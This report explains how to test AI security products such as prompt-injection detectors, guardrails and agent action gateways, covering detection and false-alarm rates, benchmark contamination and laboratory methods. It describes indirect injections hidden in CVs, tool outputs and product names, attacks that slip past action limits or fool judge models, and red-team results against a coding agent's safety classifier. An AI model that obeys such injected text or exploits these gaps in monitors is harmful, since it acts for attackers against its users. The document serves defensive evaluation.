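# Testing AI security products in proof-of-concept trials: attack replay, red-teaming and latency

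## What do AI security products do, and what is a proof-of-concept trial?

An AI security product is software that runs outside a language model and inspects the text and actions passing through an application that uses the model. It can block, alter or simply log them. Vendors also call it a guardrail or an AI firewall. Companies buy it mainly to guard against prompt injection (text that makes the model obey an attacker), leaks of confidential data, and unauthorised actions. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, an online directory page, listed 17 such products on 20 November 2026, including cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and several open-source toolkits. The lab result for every product was listed as "pending".

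Before paying, a prospective buyer can run a proof-of-concept trial, which is a time-limited test of the product on the buyer's own use case.

Vendors also use "AI security" to describe ordinary security tools with a language model inside, such as a network monitor that uses AI to sort its alarms. Those tools protect laptops and servers. This report covers products that protect AI systems, whatever technique they use.

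### One request through an agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid of AI models and traditional software. The model plans, and tools carry out the plan. Some tools only fetch information, for instance by searching a mailbox, while others change something, for instance by sending a message or running a command.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. Her request passes five points where a product can inspect it:

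1. **User prompt.** The application joins her message to the developer's standing instructions. A product can scan the message before the model receives it.
2. **Retrieved document.** The agent fetches the shop's returns policy. A product can scan the document before it enters the context, the text that the model works from.
3. **Tool call.** The model proposes to look up her order. Nothing has happened yet, so a product can still check which tool the model wants and with what parameters.
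4. **Tool output.** The order database returns a record, and outsiders may have written parts of it (a marketplace seller chooses the product's name, for example). A product can scan the record before the model receives it.
5. **Answer.** A product can check the final reply before the customer gets it.

Points 3 and 4 repeat. Once the order record is in its context, the model may call the refund tool, and the result of that call is added to the context too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this loop as the defining feature of agents. Because of it, a single customer question can require many inspections.

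Products differ in how many of these points they cover. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing checks on agents, has eight. It adds the agent's start-up and shutdown, the model's raw response, and the full context just before each call to the model. Checking the full context is useful when an application pastes documents straight into the prompt without a tool call.

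Coverage also depends on configuration, so a product can be working normally and still have no check at the point where a particular attack comes in. In Foundry, the two tool checks are still in preview and run only if someone has added them to the agent's guardrail. That guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so a team that sets strict controls on the model and then gives the agent its own guardrail can leave tool traffic unscanned. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has a similar gap. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*.

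### Prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. For example, a visitor might tell the shop's chatbot to forget about orders and write a poem about kettles. If the chatbot writes the poem, the visitor has overridden the developer's instructions, although the result is harmless.

An indirect prompt injection sits in content that the AI reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. A product that scans only user messages would miss this attack, because the instruction is in the CV rather than in anything the recruiter typed.

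Both attacks work because, as NIST explains, data and instructions do not reach a language model through separate channels. Databases once had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, since a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. He advises readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces it. How much the remaining risk matters depends on the tools the model can use. At worst, an attacker could do whatever direct access to those tools would allow, which is very little for a bot that only writes text and much more for an agent that pays refunds.

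### Kinds of product

Many products contain a detector, the part that scores a text or action as benign or malicious. The cheapest type to run is a small classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples that returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their main advantage is speed. The classifier in *GuardNet* (2026) takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is roughly 400 times faster than full language models on the same hardware, though the language models were more accurate. The classifier also cannot generate text or carry out commands, so it is less exposed to instructions in the text it scores.

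A small classifier usually receives only the text, without the user's request or a record of what the agent has done so far. The detectors in Liu's study accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and most of them miss the rest of a longer input unless somebody splits it first. The lack of context also causes false positives. In one of Liu's test tasks, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns a short confirmation. A detector named PIGuard gave that confirmation the maximum score of 1.00. If the application drops whatever the detector flags, the user's task fails even though there was no attack.

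Other products use a language model as a judge. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes one that Singapore's government technology agency runs for public-service chatbots. The judge receives the whole conversation. It first sets aside any fictional or academic framing to find the core request, then drafts a verdict, critiques the draft, and gives a final answer with high, medium or low confidence. This lets it distinguish requests by their meaning. For example, it flags a request to explain how phishing works but allows a request to explain how to recognise phishing emails.

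A judge's verdict depends heavily on the question its developers ask it. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool output and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. On another set of attacks, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, one of these judges caught more than 60% of the injections hidden in code but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so the results don't show how much a better question would narrow that gap. An attacker can also try to inject the judge, because it is a language model reading hostile text.

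Rules and data-leak filters match patterns such as forbidden words, card numbers and email addresses. They are predictable and easy to explain to an auditor. They are weak against prompt injection because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. They do better on data with a fixed format. A filter can find a sixteen-digit card number in an answer, but it will probably miss a confidential plan that the model has paraphrased. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security community, says that testers can't detect some harmful outputs from obvious patterns, and that a person or another model has to judge them.

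Controls on agent actions check what the agent is about to do rather than the text. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains its version in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. A rule might allow refunds below $500 on orders from the last 90 days. The same request always gets the same decision, whatever the model has read, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can raise the limit. Rules can also depend on earlier steps. In one AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved that sale within the previous hour.

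An attack can get past the gateway by staying within its rules. If a hidden instruction makes the shop's agent refund $400 to the wrong person, the call goes through because it is under the limit. The gateway also covers only the tool calls that the company routes through it.

Microsoft argues that none of these mechanisms is enough alone. Classifiers often get a piece of text in isolation, with no information about which tool is about to run. Traditional access control can determine whether a credential may post to a chat channel, but not whether the post is still safe once the agent has opened a confidential document. Vendors have started to combine the mechanisms. For example, AWS customers can check for prompt injection and sensitive data at the same gateway that enforces the action rules (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Some toolkits add human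 approval. OpenAI's can pause an agent before it cancels an order or runs a command. AWS warns that people grow tired of approving actions when they have to approve too many.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

A detector can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of malicious test cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign test cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. The table uses invented numbers to show one detector's results on the same 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs at two thresholds.

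| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Benign inputs flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 80 | 85% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold catches 25 more attacks and raises 70 more false alarms. This changes the balance between the detector's two types of error without improving the detector itself. A vendor who quotes only the 85% detection rate leaves out the 8% false-alarm rate that comes with it.

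Real detectors can be far more sensitive to the choice of threshold. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agents, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections at its default threshold and falsely flagged a fifth of the benign outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until only 1% of benign outputs were flagged, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections.

Researchers often publish precision and recall instead. Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real attacks. A buyer who knows how many attacks and benign prompts were tested can convert between these figures and the detection and false-positive rates. Le and colleagues report a recall of 0.868 and a precision of 0.821 for one of their judges, tested on 159 attacks and 770 benign prompts. The judge therefore caught 138 attacks and raised 30 false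 alarms, a false-positive rate of about 4%.

Some products replace the numerical threshold with named levels, and the names can mislead. Microsoft's documentation labels the "Low" setting for content such as violence "least restrictive", but according to the same documentation, that setting flags everything of low severity and above, which is the most the filter can flag. A few test inputs will show which settings flag more content.

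### Four kinds of test

A buyer may meet figures from four different kinds of test, and they answer different questions.

| Test | Who picks the attacks | Whose system | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor demonstration | The vendor | The vendor's | What can the product do under good conditions? |
| Laboratory test | The laboratory | A standard test system | How do products compare on the same attacks? |
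| Proof-of-concept trial | The buyer, often with hired testers | The buyer's, or a close copy | Is the product good enough for this application? |
| Monitoring after purchase | Real attackers | The buyer's, in live use | Does the product still work as attacks and the application change? |

Liu's laboratory study ran every detector on the same simulated agents, with attacks from public benchmarks. This makes the comparison fair, but the study left out closed commercial services, and its tool outputs were tidier than most companies' real ones.

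A trial is worth running only if it resembles production. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the application's normal interface, with all filters in place, rather than straight to the model. The model version, prompts, tools and permissions should match those in live use. Indirect attacks should enter by the same route as untrusted data. To test for poisoned documents, for example, a tester should put one through the real ingestion process rather than paste its text into the prompt. Testers should repeat each run, because the same model can resist an attack once and fall for it the next time. They should also confirm that the controls work on ordinary traffic before the attacks begin, so they can tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

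Monitoring provides evidence that a trial can't, because it records real attackers who choose their own targets. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works, so repeated failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

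## What does a vendor's detection percentage measure?

A buyer usually sees the vendor's figure long before running any test. For example, the security company CrowdStrike advertises on its *Falcon Guardian* product page 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" at a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. A footnote attributes both numbers to "internal benchmark testing" and gives no further detail. When CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would buy Pangea, an AI security company, it worded its claim a little more carefully, citing "up to 99% efficacy" in under 30 milliseconds in internal tests on a "GPU-based edge deployment".

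Even if the 99% is accurate, buyers can't infer from it what share of attacks the product would catch in their own applications. To work that out, they would need to know what the vendor counted, which kinds of attack the test included and in what proportions, what threshold the vendor used and how many false alarms it produced, which version of the product was tested and how the vendor configured it, whether the developers had trained it on similar cases, and who chose the test cases.

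### Prompts, sessions and completed attacks

A vendor's "99% detected" can refer to single prompts, whole sessions or completed attacks. Suppose a detector flags 60% of malicious prompts, and an attacker sends five in one session. If the detector's errors are independent, it misses all five in about 1% of sessions (0.4⁵), so the vendor can truthfully report either 60% or 99%. In practice, a detector that misses one wording tends to miss similar ones, so the session figure would be lower than 99%. Counting sessions is reasonable if the first alarm ends the session before any harm is done. But if the second prompt works and the first alarm comes at the fourth, the session still counts as detected even though the attack succeeded.

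Counting completed attacks brings in the model behind the product as well. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews tool calls that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains three results for it that are easy to confuse:

- The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one such command among ordinary permission prompts.
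- It missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and it warns readers not to take 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.
- In a test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs, no indirect prompt injection achieved its goal.

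An advertisement could therefore quote 89%, 93% or 100% for the same classifier. The 100% would be the least informative, because almost none of the attacks behind it would have succeeded without the classifier. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with auto mode off and no other safeguards.

The success rate for completed attacks also depends on who wrote the attacks. None of the 720 attempts in the commissioned test (72 scenarios, ten runs each) succeeded. A security researcher named Rehberger later reported success rates of roughly 60–80% against auto mode, on samples of only five runs each, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The results can both be right because Trajectory Labs used a fixed list of attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while Rehberger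 attacked the newer system directly.

### The attack mix

The mix of attacks in a test can change the detection rate substantially, even when the product and threshold stay the same. Liu broke down results by attack type on BIPIA, a public benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. A small classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that try to change how the assistant answers the user's question, but only 16% of a group that BIPIA calls active code attacks. The judge mentioned earlier, built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, caught 1% of the answer-changing injections and 61% of the active code attacks. Each had its threshold set to flag 1% of benign inputs.

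Here is what a vendor could report for each of them on three different mixes of these two attack types.

| Attack mix | Sheltron's detection rate | Qwen judge's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% answer-changing, 10% code | 79.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% answer-changing, 50% code | 51.5% | 31.0% |
| 10% answer-changing, 90% code | 23.1% | 55.0% |

The first cell is 0.9 × 87% plus 0.1 × 16%, and the others are calculated the same way. Sheltron detects more attacks until code attacks make up about two thirds of the test, after which the judge detects more. If the vendor shows them the breakdown, a company with a coding agent and a company with a customer-service bot could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

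The mix of attacks can matter even when a vendor hasn't rigged it, because vendors often use whatever attacks are easy to get. In the benchmark that accompanies OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for one of its guardrails, 949 of the 1,486 attack cases come from a single AgentDojo attack template. Hacking contests are another easy source, but they tend to have odd goals. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) advises against using a public set of 602,000 contest prompts, many of which only try to make the model print a boast that it has been hacked. HiddenLayer, itself a vendor, points out that tuning a product on such data trains it to detect that boast.

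A detector's results normally vary widely between datasets. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists measurements of Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta. Its recall was 97% on prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot. On deepset's public dataset, its F1 score was 0.24. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a vendor free to choose between them would probably publish the 97%.

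### The threshold and its false alarms

Buyers also need to know the threshold behind a detection rate, as PIGuard's drop from nearly three quarters to 2.1% on AgentDojo showed. Some vendors publish both detection and false-positive rates. NeuralTrust does so at three thresholds for its detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules. From the strictest threshold to the loosest, the share of attacks caught rises from 91.2% to 92.5%, and the share of benign prompts flagged rises from 2.1% to 2.7%. Moving the threshold therefore changes little, at least on NeuralTrust's own test set.

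*Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report that collects published results for competing detectors, found F1 and recall most often and false-positive rates least often. This is a problem because F1 doesn't show separately how often a detector misses attacks and how often it flags harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector missed many attacks when the text was about programming but rarely raised a false alarm there. Another still caught the programming attacks but flagged too many harmless legal texts. A single F1 score for unfamiliar subjects hid both problems, although the first would let attackers in and the second would block customers.

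Precision can also be misleading when the test set contains few benign cases. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,486 attacks and only 97 benign samples. At a threshold that catches 95% of the attacks, the default model's precision is 99.86%. That works out to about 1,412 true alarms and two false ones, and two false alarms out of 97 benign samples is a false-positive rate of 2.1%. A detector that flagged everything would still score a precision of 94% on this set, because attacks outnumber benign samples fifteen to one.

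The same table gives the default model a recall of zero at a 1% false-positive rate. With only 97 benign samples, a single false alarm exceeds 1%, so the threshold has to be high enough to allow none, and at that threshold the model caught no attacks. Presumably at least one benign sample scored as high as any attack. The models in this benchmark are old, so the figures don't measure how OpenAI's current products perform. But a buyer would think the guardrail excellent from its precision alone, or useless from its recall at 1% alone, and neither figure is trustworthy with so few benign samples.

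### Configuration and version

A small setting can drastically change the rate of false alarms. Sheltron accepts a label for each text's source. When Liu labelled tool outputs as tool results, Sheltron flagged 4.4% of the benign ones from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. With the generic label "other", it flagged 85.6% of them. An integrator who overlooks this label would get a product that blocks most of its traffic, and could not predict this from the vendor's figure.

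Formatting has a similar effect. When *PIDS-Bench* wrapped harmless text in JSON, a data format that many tools return, one detector's false-positive rate rose to 72%. So a vendor who tested only on plain sentences hasn't tested the formatted text that an agent's detector will receive.

The version tested matters because products and models change quickly. Anthropic names the exact releases in its comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, and notes that OpenAI had updated Codex's review mode the week before publication, which could change the results. It also says that Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection, so the test did not include the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. A buyer can use these details to check how far the tested system differs from the one on offer, but CrowdStrike's footnote contains no comparable information.

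### Liu's test of fifteen detectors

The hardest thing to learn from a vendor's page is whether the product was, in effect, trained on the test. Liu examined this in October 2026 by asking whether benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent.

That required tool outputs with reliable labels. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and without any attack in the data, which produced 339 benign outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then planted AgentDojo's attacks in the simulated emails, calendars and bank records, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching each output for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo breaks long lines when it formats its outputs. The search therefore couldn't match one of the attacks, and every output containing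 it was labelled benign.

The second source was τ-bench, in which agents serve customers of a retailer and an airline. It has no attacks, so Liu added 62 from a separate collection, InjecAgent, and placed them in product names because marketplace sellers write those. This gave 1,533 benign and 584 injected outputs. BIPIA supplied another 1,200 benign and 2,435 injected texts.

Fifteen detectors and two judges, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, scored this material. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the benign cases, then counted the injections it caught. Setting the threshold on the test data favours the detectors, because in production somebody has to choose it before seeing the data.

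The table shows a selection. The two false-alarm columns give results on the clean AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags at least one of the task's outputs.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
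| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
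| Llama judge | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, even though both simulate agents. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped places between those two agent benchmarks. With fifteen detectors, neither correlation was statistically significant.

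False alarm rates were much more consistent. Detectors that flagged many benign outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of benign AgentDojo outputs. Because a task produces three or four outputs on average, this would have stopped 69.1% of tasks with no attacker involved. The same detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. A vendor could quote either of those low rates in good faith, even though the detector would break a buyer's agent.

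Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, two detectors built for the untrusted content that agents read, caught more than 70% of the injections on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models caught between 58% and 69%, also with very few false alarms. The judges' detection was in a similar range, but each verdict requires running a model with seven or eight billion parameters. None of these did well on every benchmark. On BIPIA, Wolf Defender caught 3.5% of the injections, and nearly every detector except PIGuard missed most of the attacks that ask the assistant for some harmless but unrelated task.

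All the attacks were static. An attacker who adapts to a particular detector would evade it more often, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive results don't depend on the attacker, which is one reason to give them more weight.

### Overlap with training data

PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA because its training data included material from that benchmark. Its developers publish the data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it, complete with the surrounding emails, tables and code. The data contained, word for word, 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training, but none of the attacks from the test half.

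PIGuard's developers did nothing wrong by the usual standards of machine learning, and Liu's 95.1% comes from the test half alone. But restricting the test to those unseen attacks lowered PIGuard's score by less than three points, from 97.9%. Training on one half prepared PIGuard well for the other, because both halves come from the same source and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of text.

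A second comparison in the audit supports this. PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short standalone prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had been trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack made no visible difference when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Its training data had no detectable overlap with the test attacks, but it did include tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data, and that benchmark scores mostly measure this resemblance.

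It is less certain how far that conclusion extends, because only two of the fifteen, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, publish enough for such an audit. Liu's search found only verbatim copies, so the true overlap may be larger. Still, other work supports the general point. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin trained classifiers on 18 collections of prompts and tested them on collections left out of training. According to the summary in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ordinary splits inflated scores by several points compared with this stricter test, and many of the features that the classifiers relied on were quirks of a particular collection. That is easy to believe, since six of Fomin's collections contained only attacks and five only benign text, so a classifier could get many answers right just by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

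Third-party comparisons can have the same weakness. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 post by Mozilla.ai, tested guardrails on attacks from BIPIA and benign examples from a different dataset, WildGuardMix. It concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. But PIGuard's developers had trained it on BIPIA, and the attacks also differed from the benign examples in ways unrelated to whether they were attacks.

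Overlap through the underlying model is even harder to rule out. Many detectors start from a general language model, and *Gate AI* considers it almost certain that those models were trained on the public injection datasets. This would affect every product built on them, so it doesn't favour one vendor over another. A vendor can therefore truthfully say it never trained on a benchmark even if the underlying model was trained on it.

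### An example of good disclosure

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guardrail model for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their company, HiveTraceLab, keeps its test sets private. The paper's headline figure is that the model caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections, missing 4 of 4,417. The paper is useful because it also gives readers a lot of information for judging that figure.

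At least 27.1% of that Russian set overlapped with the training data, which the authors disclose next to the result. Removing the overlapping cases barely changed the score, but they still advise against treating it as an independent estimate because part of the set was in the training data. The English version showed only 0.07% overlap, but the authors explain that it is a translation of the same attacks, and a search within one language can't find translated copies.

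HiveTraceLab kept four internal test sets out of training, but three of them influenced which version of the model it chose. It did not record how often it consulted them, so it warns that those results may be optimistic. This is a subtler form of leakage than training on the test data. If a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck on that test set.

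The team kept the fourth set unused until the model was final, then ran the model on it once. The set had 156 Russian conversations, each with an attack and a reply. The model caught 91% of the attacks, but it also flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, or 56%, compared with 4% on the main development set. The set is small, and its safe replies were mostly role-play, which may explain the difference. But the 56% matters to a buyer who plans to screen a chatbot's replies, and the team would not have found it without the reserved set.

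The authors also recalculated their ranking without their own test sets. Their model came third among 35 guardrails on all nineteen groups of benchmarks, but fifth on the sixteen public groups alone. A vendor can therefore gain a couple of places by choosing some of the test cases, even without cheating.

### The case for keeping test sets secret

Vendors have two decent reasons for not publishing their attacks, the first of which is overfitting. Lakera, which sells a prompt-injection detector, released a benchmark called PINT in 2024 and withheld its 3,007 inputs so that nobody could train on them. Lakera argues in a webinar announcement, *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, that developers have overfitted to every public benchmark, and that 99% accuracy on a public dataset doesn't make an effective defence. HiddenLayer likewise notes that public datasets go stale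 as defenders train on them, which inflates detection rates.

The second reason is that a published list of working attacks helps attackers. HiddenLayer says this is why it doesn't release truly dangerous examples.

Both arguments have merit, and Liu's results support the first, but secrecy only stops other companies from training on the test. The vendor who owns the set can still collect its training and test data in the same way, and PIGuard's case shows how much that can help even when no attack appears in both. Lakera promises never to train its product directly on PINT's inputs. However, some of those inputs come from Lakera's own database of injections, so its product may have an advantage over competitors that have never had access to that database. An outsider can't tell how large the advantage is, if there is one.

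A vendor can keep its test set secret and still publish a lot about it. Lakera discloses PINT's size, language, five categories of input and evaluation code, and invites others to run that code on their own data. HiveTraceLab's paper goes further and reports overlap rates and a development history for sets that remain private. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* offers a practical rule for what else to publish with a score. Its software treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, attack definition, metric, threshold-setting method and testing code. Each score can also carry a flag for contamination, meaning that the developers trained on the dataset. A vendor could provide all of these details without revealing any attacks.

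Vendors could also publish the detection rate for each type of attack, so that buyers can calculate the result for their own mix. And they could let an outside party withhold some of the test attacks from them. Apollo Research did this in its work on Claude Code, retesting the strengthened classifier on a set that Anthropic never received. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, a kind of result that vendors rarely advertise.

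### Questions for the vendor

Some of the most useful questions are about whether the vendor's tests resemble the buyer's situation. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) suggests that a serious vendor will begin by asking what the buyer's agent can do, which tools it has and what data it can reach. Gray Swan sells attack testing and defences, so it gains from this advice, but a percentage measured on chatbots is indeed weak evidence of how well a product will protect an agent with access to a payment system. Gray Swan also recommends asking whom the vendor tested against, because a model that generates attacks on itself may not produce the ones it fails to detect.

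A buyer can send the following list before agreeing to a trial:

1. What counts as one case in your percentage: a prompt, a tool output, a session or a completed attack? If the product raised an alarm after the harm was done, did you count that as a detection?
2. How many cases of each attack type were there, and what was the detection rate for each? How many of the attacks arrived through documents or tool outputs rather than user messages?
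3. What threshold did you use, and is it the default that we would get? What share of benign inputs did the product flag at that threshold, out of how many?
4. What did the benign inputs look like? If our agent reads database records, did you test on any? How many complete tasks would the false alarms have stopped?
5. Which version did you test, on what date, on what hardware, and with which optional checks switched on?
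6. Who wrote the attacks, and which product or model did they have in mind?
7. Did you train on any of these cases, or on others from the same source? How did you search for overlap, and would that search find a paraphrase or a translation?
8. How many times did you run this test while you were developing the product? Do you have results from a set that you used only once, after the product was final?
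9. May we run our own cases through the same version, and will you give us the raw scores as well as the verdicts?

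## Can an independent laboratory's test replace the buyer's own trial?

If a vendor answers those questions badly, the buyer may prefer a laboratory that has no product to sell. Two laboratories in Austin, Texas, launched public test programmes for AI security products in spring 2026. SecureIQLab published its test plan in March, and NSS Labs its methodology in April. Neither appears to have released results from its programme by early December 2026, although SecureIQLab had scheduled its report for 20 July. For now, buyers can study how the two laboratories intend to test, along with a few results from SecureIQLab's tests of a single vendor's product.

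SecureIQLab thinks its test is better than a buyer's trial. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) argues that "limited proof-of-concept deployments" can't reliably evaluate AI risks, which depend on context and vary from run to run. This is partly right, since few buyers could write thousands of attacks or install all eighteen products on the laboratory's list of candidates, which includes Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Check Point's Lakera. But to replace a trial, the test also has to resemble the buyer's situation, and the methodology gives enough detail to judge how closely it does.

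### What SecureIQLab tests

The plan contains 24 attack scenarios in three groups:

- **Input (8 scenarios).** These cover direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks disguised by encoding or another language, and harmful content planted in a database. They also cover users who submit personal data or card numbers, oversized prompts, and floods of requests.
- **Output (13 scenarios).** Here the laboratory tries to extract confidential data or the developer's instructions, or to make one user's data appear in another user's session. It also checks for dangerous commands and database queries written by the model, toxic text, invented citations, and unsafe use of plugins.
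- **Retrieval (3 scenarios).** These cover weaknesses in the database that supplies documents to the model, documents with hidden instructions, and documents with false information meant to distort a business decision.

A total score over such different problems is hard to interpret, because a product could be excellent at stopping hidden instructions but have no feature for spotting invented citations. A company whose main worry is poisoned documents should look up the scenarios on indirect injection and ignore most of the others.

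Eight more scenarios test for false positives, using harmless text that looks like an attack. For example, an employee might write training material about prompt injection, ask for an explanation of a server command, or paste a sixteen-digit number that isn't a payment card. Others involve quoted malicious text, order numbers that resemble passwords, prompts in mixed scripts, personnel policies on harassment, and very long documents. The list is sensible, and a buyer could borrow it. However, none of the eight covers the ordinary records that an agent's tools return, which caused many false alarms in several of Liu's detectors.

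SecureIQLab's test covers little about agents. It excludes standalone agent firewalls and firewalls for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. Only the plugin scenario deals directly with excessive agency, where an AI system takes actions it shouldn't, and SecureIQLab says that even this scenario doesn't evaluate full agent infrastructure. An online shop that wants to stop its agent from paying false refunds would learn little from the results. The laboratory also excludes products that assess a company's AI systems but don't intervene while they run, and ordinary web firewalls with no protection specific to language models.

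### How SecureIQLab runs the test

SecureIQLab installs each product in front of one or more applications that it has built and filled with synthetic documents and personal data. Each vendor gets an isolated environment, so no product can learn from the attacks on another. The laboratory first checks that the product intercepts traffic and blocks a few simple attacks. Then it runs the scenarios with a mix of automated scripts and human testers. It repeats each test case, but the plan doesn't specify how many times.

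SecureIQLab tests every product on the vendor's recommended default settings, without custom rules. It reasons that companies commonly deploy products this way, and default settings also prevent a vendor from tuning its product for the test. But a buyer who changes the threshold or adds rules for its own tools is in effect running a different product from the one tested.

Vendors receive their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. If a vendor can show that SecureIQLab misconfigured its product, the laboratory will do a limited retest, and it applies any scoring change to every vendor. SecureIQLab makes the final decision.

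A vendor can also ask to withdraw, but only on one of three grounds: the product is outside the test's scope, it is not yet generally available, or SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results would not serve the public interest. The vendor can ask at any time until the dispute phase ends, even after it has seen its score. If SecureIQLab agrees at that stage, it lists the vendor as "Tested, not published". This label doesn't necessarily mean that the product failed, since a beta version would get the same label, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask the vendor for the unpublished result.

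### What AMTSO registration means

SecureIQLab registered the test with AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. AMTSO (2019) describes its standard as a protocol for how testers and vendors behave and what they must tell each other. The standard doesn't prescribe which attacks to use.

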